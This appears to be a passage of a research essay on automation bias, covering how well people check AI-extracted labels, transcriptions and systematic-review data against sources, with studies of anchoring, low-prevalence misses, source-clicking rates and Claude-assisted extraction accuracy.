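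Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a language model's suggested labels influence human annotators. They had 410 crowdworkers label 200 quotations from community conversations about health and vaccination in New York and 200 from conversations about local problems in Boston. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. For the New York quotations, these majorities chose 40% of GPT-4's proposed labels when the annotators couldn't see them, and between 81% and 87% when they could, depending on how the screen presented them.

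This changed what the data appeared to show. In the unaided labels, basing decisions on data was the least common personal motive for vaccination, with 4 quotations. With GPT-4's suggestions, it had 19 and tied for second. Agreement between annotators also rose, which researchers normally take as a sign of reliability. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without help, but on 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance. The annotators worked no faster with the suggestions, though they felt more confident in most comparisons.

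The labels had no agreed right answers, so these results don't prove that the annotators were wrong to follow GPT-4. Some of its suggestions may have pointed to themes they had overlooked. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels sentences in several languages by what they reveal about the speaker, found examples of this. The model linked an Italian remark about food not looking vegetarian to the label "vegetarian", a connection the human annotators had missed. The project showed its annotators the model's labels only after they had made their own judgments, to keep that benefit without the anchoring.

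Anchoring can also distort a test of the tool. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the unaided labels and then against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its answers were the same. A project that tests an AI tool against a corrected version of the tool's own transcription risks the same mistake. Any error the corrector missed will count as a correct reading, so the tool's error rate will look too low. Someone needs to transcribe at least the test sample without seeing the tool's version.

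### When errors are rare

Four of the seven scored values (57%) in the emissions experiment were wrong, whereas a good AI tool might get 5% or fewer wrong. People tend to find a smaller share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

The effect comes mainly from a change in how willing people are to report a problem. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from ability. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well someone can tell wrong values from right ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person needs before rejecting a value. In the standard version of the theory, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

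- share of wrong values caught = Φ(d′/2 − c)
- share of right values rejected = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

A checker with a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral criterion of 0 catches 84% of the errors and rejects 16% of the correct values. If the criterion rises to 0.8, the same checker, with the same eyesight and knowledge, catches only 58% of the errors but rejects just 4% of the correct values.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, on tasks ranging from finding a letter among others to screening luggage and medical images. When targets were rare, the criterion (how much evidence people needed before reporting a target) rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity (how well they could tell targets from non-targets) did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies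 seem to have been more likely to be published if they found large effects.

Expertise does not remove the problem. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 cancer cases and 50 healthy ones into a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months. The radiologists missed far more of the cancers during normal screening than when they read the same cases in a set where half were positive.

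Comparing a face with a photograph is closer to comparing a transcription with a page. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an earlier experiment in which people missed a quarter of the mismatched faces when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly half of them when only 10% were. Other face-matching results are mixed. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites two studies that found no significant difference in performance, and says it is unclear how rarity affects people who have an AI aid.

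In *You shall not pass*, a study of identity checks, people made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer, matching or mismatched. The many wrong values in the emissions experiment could have made participants more willing to reject values. The same people might catch a smaller share of the errors in a table that is 95% right. Students in Skitka's flight-simulator study followed about two thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, which made up only 6% of events. That result is consistent with an effect of rarity, but the tasks differ too much to attribute it to rarity.

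Historians who check a table may be slightly less prone to this shift because they rarely learn straight away whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that gave feedback after every trial, probably because the feedback kept reminding people how rare the targets were. In some tasks the shift appeared only with feedback.

But people can also learn that errors are rare because somebody tells them. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which undergraduates looked for cancerous cells in images. The students knew the share of cancerous images in each block and got no feedback in the main part of the experiment. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. An archive that tells its volunteers a tool is 98% accurate might make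 them less watchful in the same way.

Adding more checkers did not solve this. If each of three independent people catches an error with probability p, a majority catches it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

A majority vote among three people helps only when each person is more likely than not to catch the error. If each had a 0.489 chance of catching it, as in the cell experiment, a majority would catch it with a probability of about 0.484, slightly worse than one person. In a transcription project, counting an objection from any one of the three would catch more errors than a majority vote, but it would also raise more false alarms.

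Planting known errors is another possible remedy. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 undergraduates search for a T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the displays. Adding extra displays with a known T, and showing the students where it was, helped them find more of the other Ts without more false alarms. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that the researchers planted more often. Planting wrong digits might therefore help checkers notice other wrong digits while they continued to overlook skipped lines. The project would also have to remove the planted errors afterwards.

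### Checking against manuscripts

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that gave people AI transcriptions with known errors, let them compare the transcriptions with the manuscript, and counted how many errors they caught. The detection rates from emissions tables are a poor substitute because the tables were in easily read print, so a participant who looked at the right cell could see at once that a digit was wrong. Someone checking a faded surname in a manuscript may look carefully and still not know whether the transcription is correct.

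Research on historical documents tends to test the extraction tools rather than the people checking their output. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026) compared five machine workflows with a manual transcription of physicians' entries from 1912 and 1921, typed twice to catch mistakes. The best single workflow recovered more than 97% of the entries in each year. Where the machine and manual versions differed, the comparison could not show which was right, and resolving those cases from the page images is left to future work.

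In *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026), people compare lines from a dataset's existing transcription with images of the handwriting. They see only the lines where a program's own reading differs from the transcription by more than 25% of the characters, so they know that something may be badly wrong. A slip like "Votes" for "Vetos" changes only 4% of a fifty-character line and would not reach them.

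*Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) comes closer to a historian's experience. Three medievalists on the research team judged transcriptions of a court roll about fifty years older than the ones used to train their HTR model. The model made 24 errors in 161 words. Gemini's corrections reduced that to 10, but the team concluded that the corrected text might mislead researchers where the rougher one would not. The medievalists assessed the text but weren't tested on finding its errors, so their judgment gives no catch rate. If the low-prevalence effect holds for manuscripts, though, a reader might find a smaller share of the 10 errors than of the 24.

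## Do people check AI answers against the source when checking is left to them?

Wherever researchers have counted, people seldom open the source. The participants in the emissions experiment missed about a third of the wrong values even though they had instructions to check. A historian working alone first has to decide whether to look at all. If the historian opens the source for a random selection of values, then:

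share of errors caught = share of values checked × share of errors caught when checking.

Someone who checks one value in ten at random, and catches two thirds of the errors in the values they check, will catch about 7% of all errors (0.1 × 0.67). In practice, people check the values that look suspicious, which should catch more errors than checking at random, though perhaps not many more when the errors look plausible.

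### Clicks from AI answers to sources

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates put questions to nine AI systems, such as why leaves change colour in the fall. The students had to judge the accuracy of each answer, but nobody mentioned the references to them. Of the nine systems, ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over references (about 22%) and clicking on them (about 12%). The students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even when it came from Qwen, whose references scored lowest for accuracy.

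Twelve students are too few to give a reliable rate, and it is unclear whether they clicked on 12% of the references or clicked on a reference in 12% of the answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so in the first case they opened about one per answer (0.12 × 9.5 ≈ 1.1), which might be enough for a question about leaves. In the second case, they judged about 88% of the answers without opening any references. Some students may also have already known the answer, or read a source's title without clicking on it.

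Much larger logs of ordinary web searches show even less clicking. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed web browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google results pages. About 18% of searches produced an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary at the top of the page. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

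The true figure for cited sources may be a little higher than 1%, because the researchers matched clicks only to the first three links in each summary. They also collected the pages in April, when some summaries may have already changed. Most people searching the web don't need to be as careful as a scholar, and someone looking up how long to boil an egg can reasonably read the summary and leave.

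People who use AI for research have more reason to check. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed more than 250,000 queries to Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. Asta's ScholarQA tool answers questions with reports on the scientific literature. Clicking a citation opens a card with excerpts from the cited paper and a link to a web page about it. Users followed a link from 5.5% of the reports that a language model rated high quality and 3.8% of those it rated low quality.

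If people had clicked mainly to verify the report, one might expect more clicks on the bad ones. Haddad and colleagues treat a click as a sign that the user found the report useful, and users who clicked were more likely to come back. So some clicks probably came from people looking for something to read.

However, users could check a claim against the excerpts on the card without following the link. They opened these cards 27% more often, in relative terms, on their fourth query than on their first. Some people may learn to check with practice, though those who stayed for a fourth query may have been unusually careful from the start. Half of ScholarQA's users also went back to an earlier report. A historian could similarly keep returning to an AI-generated table and eventually treat it as the source.

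None of these logs come from archives, and clicks could understate how often historians check, because a historian may have the page image open in another window or the letter on the desk. But checking also takes a historian more effort. Opening a web page takes a second, whereas finding one surname in a letter with poor handwriting can take several minutes, and an undigitised letter may require a trip.

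### What people report about their own checking

Surveys of workers also suggest that many people skip checks. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite a global study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which found that 66% of employees rely on AI output without checking its accuracy. They also cite a survey by the accounting firm EY, in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked AI content.

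Those figures depend heavily on wording. A person who skipped one check last year and a person who never checks could both count towards the 66%. "Regularly" is just as vague, since it could mean every answer or one a week. Ryser and colleagues describe the 66% as people who rely on unchecked output and, a page later, as people who trust it, though relying on output is different from trusting it.

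Self-report would be weak evidence even with better wording. People tend to overstate habits they think they should have, and they may count rereading an answer as verifying it. They also cannot report errors they missed. In Ryser and colleagues' own survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, one participant wrote of hallucinations, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

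About two thirds of the ChatGPT users in that survey had noticed hallucinations. Of these, 58% said poor content was the main sign, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. Judging an answer this way may work when it contradicts itself, but not when it contains a misreading like "Votes" for "Vetos". Some participants said they trusted ChatGPT less when the answer mattered more. One reported 100% trust when a mistake would do no harm and 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. But lower trust only helps people catch errors if it leads them to look something up.

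There is less evidence about historians. The University of Luxembourg reports that over 90% of 60 respondents at its centre for digital history were using AI, but that figure doesn't show how many check its answers. Two British teams began wider surveys in 2026. Kidd (2026) invited people to answer 28 questions about how AI is changing the way they search and interpret archival records, in *Participate in a survey on generative AI and archival research practices*. The Dutch historical society KNHG advertised the other survey, of historians in the UK, in *University of Sheffield survey on AI use by historians* (2026). Neither team appears to have published results yet.

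The most useful question for such a survey would be about a particular occasion, such as "How many lines of your last AI transcription did you compare with the image?" Respondents can more easily exaggerate how much they check when the question is general, such as "Do you verify AI output?"

### Archive users' distrust

Historians may check more than other people do, because their profession expects them to see the original. The American Historical Association, in *Artificial Intelligence in History Education* (2025), tells teachers that students must learn to treat any generative AI output as possibly false unless someone has verified it. In interviews, many people who work with archives express the same distrust.

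Ma, Dedema and Cox (2026), in *A dancing bear, a colleague, or a sharpened toolbox*, surveyed 37 digital humanities scholars who had used generative AI in their research and interviewed 15 of them in 2024. A historian in the United States with 30 years' experience of digital work said that trust "only comes after I verify everything it produces". Another scholar reran AI-written code to make sure it worked, and a third measured the accuracy of several models before choosing one. However, the historian who verified everything also deliberately kept AI out of much of their research, which left less to check.

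Scholars who were keener on AI often valued it because it would save them reading. One, who worked with five million pages of Dutch East India Company records, described a search that returns 30 documents of 20 pages each. If GPT could pick out the three most relevant, the scholar would have 60 pages to read instead of 600. A historian who worked this way could check every word of those three documents without ever seeing the other 540 pages.

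Another scholar pasted bad OCR of nineteenth-century sources into ChatGPT and described the result as "much cleaner, much closer to the original". The scholar could see that the text was cleaner without checking the source, but would have had to compare it with the page to know that it was closer, and did not mention doing so. The historian who verified everything, by contrast, preferred an obviously bad transcription to "the one that looks good but isn't".

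Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and Kowald (2026), in *What Do Humanities Scholars Need*, held focus groups about software that would recommend documents in a digital archive of medieval charters, and analysed the responses of 18 participants who did research. These participants wanted to know why the software recommended a document so they could verify the reason themselves. Some feared that AI hallucinations could be "devastating" for a scholarly archive.

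But archivists and curators wanted traceable recommendations most. The participants who mainly used the archive talked more about finding charters that contrasted with the ones they had. Only five of the 18 participants were mainly users, so this difference may not mean much. The archive also had no recommendation software yet, so the groups discussed mock-ups, and nobody could compare what participants said with what they clicked.

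### How historians used digitised newspapers

Historians' use of digitised newspapers gives a better idea of whether they follow their principles, because citations record some of what they did. Companies ran OCR on old newspapers and sold access to databases that historians could search by keyword. Milligan (2013), in *Illusionary Order*, counted how often Canadian history dissertations cited each newspaper before and after this change, covering 67 dissertations from 1998 and 69 from 2010.

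| Newspaper | Searchable in an online database | Citations, 1998 | Citations, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto Star | Yes | 74 | 753 |
| Montreal Gazette | No | 136 | 162 |
| Toronto Telegram | No | 31 | 19 |

Citations of the Star rose from about 1.1 to 10.9 per dissertation, while those of the Gazette rose by only 19% and those of the Telegram fell by 39%. In the *Canadian Historical Review*, the Globe and Mail, which also had a database, went from rarely cited in 1997–2002 to the most cited newspaper in 2005–2011. Historians may have become slightly more interested in Toronto, but hardly enough to explain a tenfold increase.

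The text behind these searches was often poor. In *Illusionary Order*, a 2012 blog post for Active History, Milligan gave the example of a story that the search engine missed despite its vivid headline and picture, and blamed faulty OCR. The historian Tim Hitchcock reported in *Academic History Writing and its Disconnects* that OCR had correctly transcribed only 48% of the significant words in the Burney collection of eighteenth-century British newspapers, and concluded that nobody could find the other 52%.

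That is slightly too gloomy, because an article that names someone three times gives the search three chances. If each had an independent 48% chance of being correct, the search would find the article with a probability of

1 − 0.52³ ≈ 86%.

The real probability is probably lower, because a badly printed patch spoils several words at once. If an article names a person only once, a search for that name is slightly more likely to miss the article than to find it.

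Hitchcock's main complaint in *Confronting the Digital* (2013) was that historians hid how they worked. They searched by keyword while pretending to have read widely, and cited the paper edition of articles they had read online. Hitchcock argued that they had kept "the form of scholarly good practice" but ignored the principles behind it. A footnote to the Toronto Star looks the same whether the author read through months of microfilm or typed a name into a search box. Readers likewise can't tell from a footnote to a letter whether the historian read the letter or copied its contents from an AI answer.

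In the newspaper case, historians adopted a convenient tool very quickly, and many neither examined its faults nor told readers they had used it. This supports a worry about unexamined and undisclosed use, but it is weaker evidence that historians will accept misreadings. Someone who found an article by keyword could usually read it as an image of the printed page, so a garbled word in the OCR would not change what they thought the article said. The bad OCR instead hid other articles from their searches.

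In an interview for Jaillant and Aske's *Are Users of Digital Archives Ready for the AI Era* (2024), a doctoral researcher said that someone studying a single digitised text closely can allow for its mistakes, but errors in a database's transcriptions can make sources "invisible" to anyone searching it. AI transcriptions contain fewer errors than the old OCR did, so they could make more sources findable. But they are also more pleasant to read than bad OCR, so historians may be more tempted to skip checking them against the image.

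### References to works that do not exist

Fabricated references are one of the few visible signs in print that AI output went unchecked. Language models sometimes invent publications, and Ouyang and Narechania had to decide how to score invented or inaccessible references when they assessed 1,517 references from the nine chatbots. If an invented reference appears in a published paper, the author cannot have read the work, and the reviewers evidently didn't look for it. Such a reference is stronger evidence of a failure to check than what people report about themselves in surveys.

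A count of such references still would not show how often authors check their references, because an author who looked up 49 of 50 and an author who looked up none could each end up with one fabrication. The count would also leave out real works that do not support the claims they are cited for. It might also include a few mistakes unrelated to AI, such as a garbled title that one author copied from another.

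Such counts would show even less about how historians read archives. Anyone can search a library catalogue and find within minutes that a cited article does not exist, and software can do this for thousands of papers. But when an AI tool misreads a letter, the letter still exists and the footnote gives the right box and folder. A reader has to look at the letter itself to find out that it was signed "Carver" and not "Carter".

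## Is AI extraction with a human checker less accurate than human extraction?

A large comparison in medicine found that AI extraction with a human checker was slightly more accurate than human extraction, though both methods got about one item in ten wrong. The evidence comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers gather all the studies they can find on a question, such as whether a treatment works, extract data from each into a table, and combine the results. Methodologists have counted the errors in such tables for two decades, so there is a human error rate to compare AI tools with.

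For a drug trial, the fields might include the number of patients in each group, their average age and how many had side effects. As when filling in a table from a ledger, the reviewer has to find the right passage, copy the figure correctly and put it in the right column. But the work is easier because the articles are in clear print, the reviewers define each field beforehand, and two people who disagree can usually settle the matter by looking at the article again, which isn't always possible with a faded manuscript. Reviewers sometimes also have to calculate a figure, such as the number of women when an article reports only how many patients were men.

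### How many errors people make without AI

*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) reviewed six studies of data extraction errors and found error rates of up to 50%. These rates depend heavily on what a study counts. If one of twenty figures extracted from an article is wrong, that could count as a 5% error rate or as one faulty article.

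Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, checked 201 published reviews of side effects against the original sources. The reviews used results from 10,386 trials, and the team could not reproduce the data for 17.0% of them. One review reported 482 patients with heart failure when the trial had reported 68, because 482 was the number of patients who had stopped treatment due to its toxicity.

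About 30% of the cases in that 17.0% may not have been mistakes, because the side effect was defined too vaguely to tell what the right figure was. In 83% of the reviews, two people were reported to have extracted the data, so having a second person did not guarantee accuracy. When Xu and colleagues recalculated 288 pooled results with corrected figures, the direction of the effect changed in 10 and statistical significance changed in 19.

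The largest experiment on human extraction tested how much a second person helps. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 postgraduates in medicine and health sciences at three centres in China. The students extracted results from ten trials of the antibiotic amoxicillin and ten of surgery for broken wrists. Each trial required only four numbers: the size of each of the two groups, and how many people in each had a particular side effect. The students first worked alone. Then 43 pairs compared their tables and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

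Working alone, the students got at least one of the four numbers wrong in 65% of the drug trials and 60% of the surgical ones. After the comparison, those rates were still 45% and 40%. A preprint of the same experiment, by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), also reports that 35% of the individual numbers were wrong before the comparison and 22% after it.

That improvement is smaller than one might expect. If two people's errors were independent, both would be wrong on

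0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 12%

of the numbers. So the remaining 22% suggests that some articles misled both members of a pair, or that pairs sometimes settled on the wrong answer.

The comparison also did not reduce errors in which a student copied the right numbers but assigned them to the wrong group. These errors affected 10% of trials before the comparison and 13% after it, while other numerical errors fell from 52% to 30%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the students focused on whether the numbers were right and overlooked which group they belonged to.

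The students were reading in a foreign language, and those with prior experience made fewer errors, so their error rates are probably higher than a professional team's. Zhu and colleagues cite two earlier trials with much lower rates. Error rates in those trials were 17.7% and 16% when one person extracted the data and another verified it, and 14.5% and 15% when two people extracted the data independently.

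People can do far better on simple questions. In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, by Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues, two researchers independently extracted 416 values and disagreed on only six (1.4%). Most of the values were about reporting, such as whether an article included a conflict-of-interest statement.

### A person checking Claude, or a person checking a colleague

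Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues made the comparison in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025). The study covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies, extracted during six real systematic reviews on subjects ranging from bereavement care to hospital infections. It used three versions of Anthropic's Claude that were released between late 2023 and mid-2024 and are now old. A US government agency and the research institute RTI International paid for the study.

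*Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024) describes two teams that worked on the same articles. In the human-only team, one person extracted the data and another checked the result for completeness and accuracy. In the AI-assisted team, someone wrote the prompts, Claude extracted the data, and a person checked the result in the same way.

A third group, the adjudicators, then compared the two tables without knowing which was which. Where the tables disagreed, an adjudicator checked the article, decided which team was wrong and rated how serious the error was. A second adjudicator reviewed these decisions, and a third settled any disagreements between the first two. The reference standard was the human team's table with the adjudicators' corrections.

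Gartlehner (2025), in a later talk with the same title, breaks the errors down by type:

| | Claude with a human checker | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| **All incorrect items** | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| **Major errors** | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| **Median time per study** | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

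Accuracy was 91.0% with AI and 89.0% without it. Across 9,341 items, the AI-assisted team made about 190 fewer errors, but only about 19 fewer major errors, which are those that could lead to a wrong conclusion if left uncorrected. The difference in major errors was small enough to be chance. The time saved was more substantial, at a median of 41 minutes per study, although the AI-assisted team took longer in the review of nerve blocks (85 minutes against 60).

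Error rates differed much more between reviews than between methods. In early results from two of the reviews, the human-only team got 6.5% of items wrong in one and 15.4% in the other, while the AI-assisted team got 5.5% and 13.6% wrong.

The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that a language model "can improve accuracy". The published version says only that AI assistance "may offer a viable, more efficient alternative" to human-only methods. The more cautious wording seems right because the rate of major errors differed so little.

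### Why the result doesn't measure automation bias

The study compares finished tables, so the headline figures don't reveal how many of Claude's errors the checkers caught. If the checkers introduced no errors of their own, then:

final error rate = Claude's error rate × (1 − share of errors caught).

The final error rate alone doesn't show how carefully the checkers worked. A rate of 9% could mean that Claude got 10% of items wrong and the checkers caught a tenth of those errors, which would suggest serious overreliance. It could also mean that Claude got 30% wrong and the checkers caught 70% of those errors, which would suggest fairly careful checking.

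Other research gives only a rough idea of which is closer. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) found that AI tools working without a checker got between 4% and 31% of extracted items wrong, with a median of 14%. If Claude had a 14% error rate in the six reviews, the checkers caught about 36% of its errors (1 − 9/14). But the tasks and models differed, and Claude's error rate could have been anywhere in that range.

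The human-only team's checker was also prone to accepting errors, because they were reviewing a colleague's table. Survey researchers warn about this kind of dependent verification. The study therefore suggests that a person checking Claude's table produces one about as good as a person checking a colleague's, though both checkers might have missed many errors.

The two teams also had different members, so some of the 2-point gap could reflect who was on each team or the quality of the prompts. The two tables agreed on 77.2% of items, and the adjudicators consulted the articles to settle disagreements, so an error that appeared in both tables would probably have counted as correct. If an ambiguous sentence misled the human team, Claude and Claude's checker, both error rates would be too low.

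### Accuracy varies with the field

Accuracy varies widely between variables, which the overall averages don't show. Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Data extraction by generative artificial intelligence*, ran eight language models on thousands of studies with hundreds of variables. Macnamara (2026), summarising the results in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, a commentary for *Psychological Bulletin*, reports that the models together took less than an hour to do work that would have taken a person an estimated 6,500 hours or more. But their accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable and was consistently below that of the human extractors. The comparison with humans assumes that the human extractors were right, which is doubtful given the human error rates.

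Smaller studies show the same spread. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, the AI extracted 23 kinds of information with a mean accuracy of 92.0%. It always identified a study's country correctly, but it was right only 57.6% of the time about how long after a Covid infection participants had enrolled. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, mean accuracy was 73%, and a quarter of the extracted costs were wrong.

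Lagisz and colleagues tested Elicit, a commercial AI tool that extracts data from articles, on seven reviews in ecology and other life sciences. They adjusted their prompts on eight articles per review, aiming to get at least seven of the eight answers right for each variable. They succeeded for 70 of the 90 variables, but accuracy tended to fall on eight new articles.

Elicit's answers also depended on who ran it and when. When another team member ran the same prompts from a different account, 90% of the values matched but only 46% of the supporting quotations did. Elicit made its "high accuracy" mode the default in spring 2025, and only 77% of the values from that mode matched the original run. A published review that used Elicit might therefore be hard to reproduce a few months later, even with the same articles and prompts.

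*Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit with a human reviewer on 20 healthcare trials and found that Elicit was more often incomplete than wrong. Only 4.3% of Elicit's extractions contradicted the reviewer's, but 45.7% matched only in part. That share was 95% for the effects of the treatment, usually the most important field.

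*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and GPT-4o mini on 58 trials and also found that the main weakness was omission. The models' extractions were usually correct but left out a lot of relevant information. Prompts written for the particular medical field recovered up to 15% more of it.

These studies tested the tools without a human checker, so they show where a checker would have the most errors to correct, but not whether the checker would correct them.

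### Trials with newer models

*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, an April 2026 paper, notes that most evaluations have used a single model, a small dataset or a single run. Trials with human participants are even smaller.

Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, ran a randomised trial with OpenAI's 2025 model o3. Four physicians and a pharmacist in Japan each summarised and assessed four articles about mpox, some with an AI summary and some without. Accuracy was 100% both with and without the summary. Participants took 7.9 minutes less per article with the summary, after adjustment for differences between people and articles, but this difference could have been due to chance.

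That perfect score is limited evidence because there were only 20 results, and one of the researchers judged whether each one captured the article's intended meaning. Because no errors were recorded, the test can't show whether AI makes people less careful. The model also received only the first 10,000 characters of each article, perhaps half of an average one. Since accuracy was still 100%, the scoring probably did not depend much on results reported after that point.

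A more demanding trial is under way. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) describes the plan to compare the two methods on 100 Canadian trials in children, with 70 fields for each. The trial uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, and otherwise closely follows Gartlehner and colleagues' design. The adjudicator will not check items on which the two teams agree, so any error both teams make will again go uncounted.

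The evidence on the newest models is mostly demonstrations by developers. *ReviewPilot* (2026), a system that ran on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, needed a few corrections after people checked its output against the sources. Some of these corrections restored the number of participants in a study. The developers do not estimate how many errors the checkers missed, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate either the model or its checkers were.

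### Macnamara's proposed experiment

Macnamara, a psychologist at Purdue University, argues that nobody has established whether AI biases the people who use it to extract data. "AI-induced bias" is Macnamara's term for automation bias when the automation is AI. Macnamara suspects that people may be especially prone to it because AI systems adapt to their input and often imitate experts, unlike the simple automation in the early experiments.

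On this view, AI influences researchers before they accept any wrong value. A tool that only highlights passages may lead them to prioritize those passages over the rest of the article. A tool that extracts the values takes them a step further from the text. Macnamara also warns of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which researchers believe they have considered everything when they have seen only what the AI showed them.

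The effect might depend on whether people give the AI the role of an assistant to the researcher, an independent second coder (someone who extracts the same data separately), or a judge that decides between conflicting answers. Macnamara expects researchers to defer less to an assistant than to a second coder or a judge, because the word "assistant" implies lower rank.

Jansen and colleagues recommend that researchers take responsibility for every final decision, whatever the AI's role. Macnamara agrees with the aim but cites a 2013 study by Van Dongen and Van Maanen, in which people who felt more responsible for an outcome relied more on an algorithm's decisions and less on their own. Perhaps people who worry about making a mistake turn to whichever source they believe is more accurate. The study did not concern data extraction, so the effect may not apply there. Even so, asking researchers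 to sign for their data will not necessarily make them check it more.

To test these ideas, Macnamara proposes randomly assigning skilled researchers to four groups:

- AI as an assistant
- AI as an independent second coder
- AI as a judge
- no AI.

Each researcher would work on a new review or repeat the extraction for an existing one. Those using AI would record their time, their prompts, the AI's output, the steps in their own search and the source of each value. If AI biases them, they should make more inaccurate decisions than those working without it.

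Random assignment would remove the problem of different teams. The experimenters could also use the records of what the AI first proposed to count how many of its errors people accepted. Deciding which values are right would be harder. Macnamara suggests comparing them with the original published analysis, but Xu and colleagues found extraction errors in 85% of the reviews they checked. Macnamara's other suggestion, to have independent researchers look for errors in the no-AI group's work, is safer.

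Measuring only total accuracy in the experiment could still hide the bias, because an aid can mislead people and still raise their overall score, as Skitka's did. And if people accepted many wrong values, trust in the machine might not be the reason, because people also miss a colleague's errors. To test this, a fifth group could check the same values while believing that a colleague had extracted them.

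*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) used GPT-4 only to look for discrepancies after people had extracted all the data by hand, expressly to avoid automation bias. But *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that developers of review systems with human checks have rarely evaluated whether users trust AI output without checking it.

### Are the remaining errors different?

For someone who only wants a table as accurate as usual, Gartlehner and colleagues' study supports using AI with a checker for published trials. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a smaller test that also favors this approach. Two medical researchers each extracted data from 90 articles. With suggestions from a model called LEADS, they were 85% accurate, compared with 80% without, and worked 27% faster. This is weak support, because the test had only two participants and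 the model's developers ran it.

The objection is that two tables with the same error rate can contain different kinds of errors. AI errors may follow a pattern, like those of people who correct a program's labels, and other teams that use the same model may repeat them. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, Claude got 98 of 1,873 items wrong, and 79 of those errors concerned the number of participants. Most of the errors came from failing to work out a figure that the article only implied. *AI-driven evidence synthesis* presents this pattern as good news because a checker can concentrate on participant numbers. But that works only if someone has found the pattern, and a checker who trusts the table may not look for one.

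Some AI errors follow no pattern. Gartlehner describes an early test in which Claude 2 extracted 160 items from ten articles and got six wrong. When the team ran the same prompts four weeks later, Claude made about as many errors, but nearly all were on different variables. Claude's extractions also exposed 21 minor errors in the human-extracted table, including a 1.1 that should have been 11.1.

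The kinds of errors left in the six reviews were also fairly similar with and without AI. Missing data made up about 61% of the errors in the AI-assisted tables (5.5/9.0) and 59% in the human-only ones (6.5/11.0). The clearest difference was in fabricated data, with about 75 items against 47. These errors remained after checking, so the errors in Claude's original output may have been quite different. On this evidence, it is plausible that AI leaves a different kind of error in particular fields, but this is unproven for whole tables.

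The comparison is less reassuring for historians, because few of these studies used documents like theirs. Lagisz and colleagues excluded articles that Elicit could not read, usually old ones stored as scans. Patient records come closer, since they are unpublished and less uniform than articles. *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* reports that manual review of eye patients' charts was 82.3% accurate, while review with the AI tool was 97.1% accurate.

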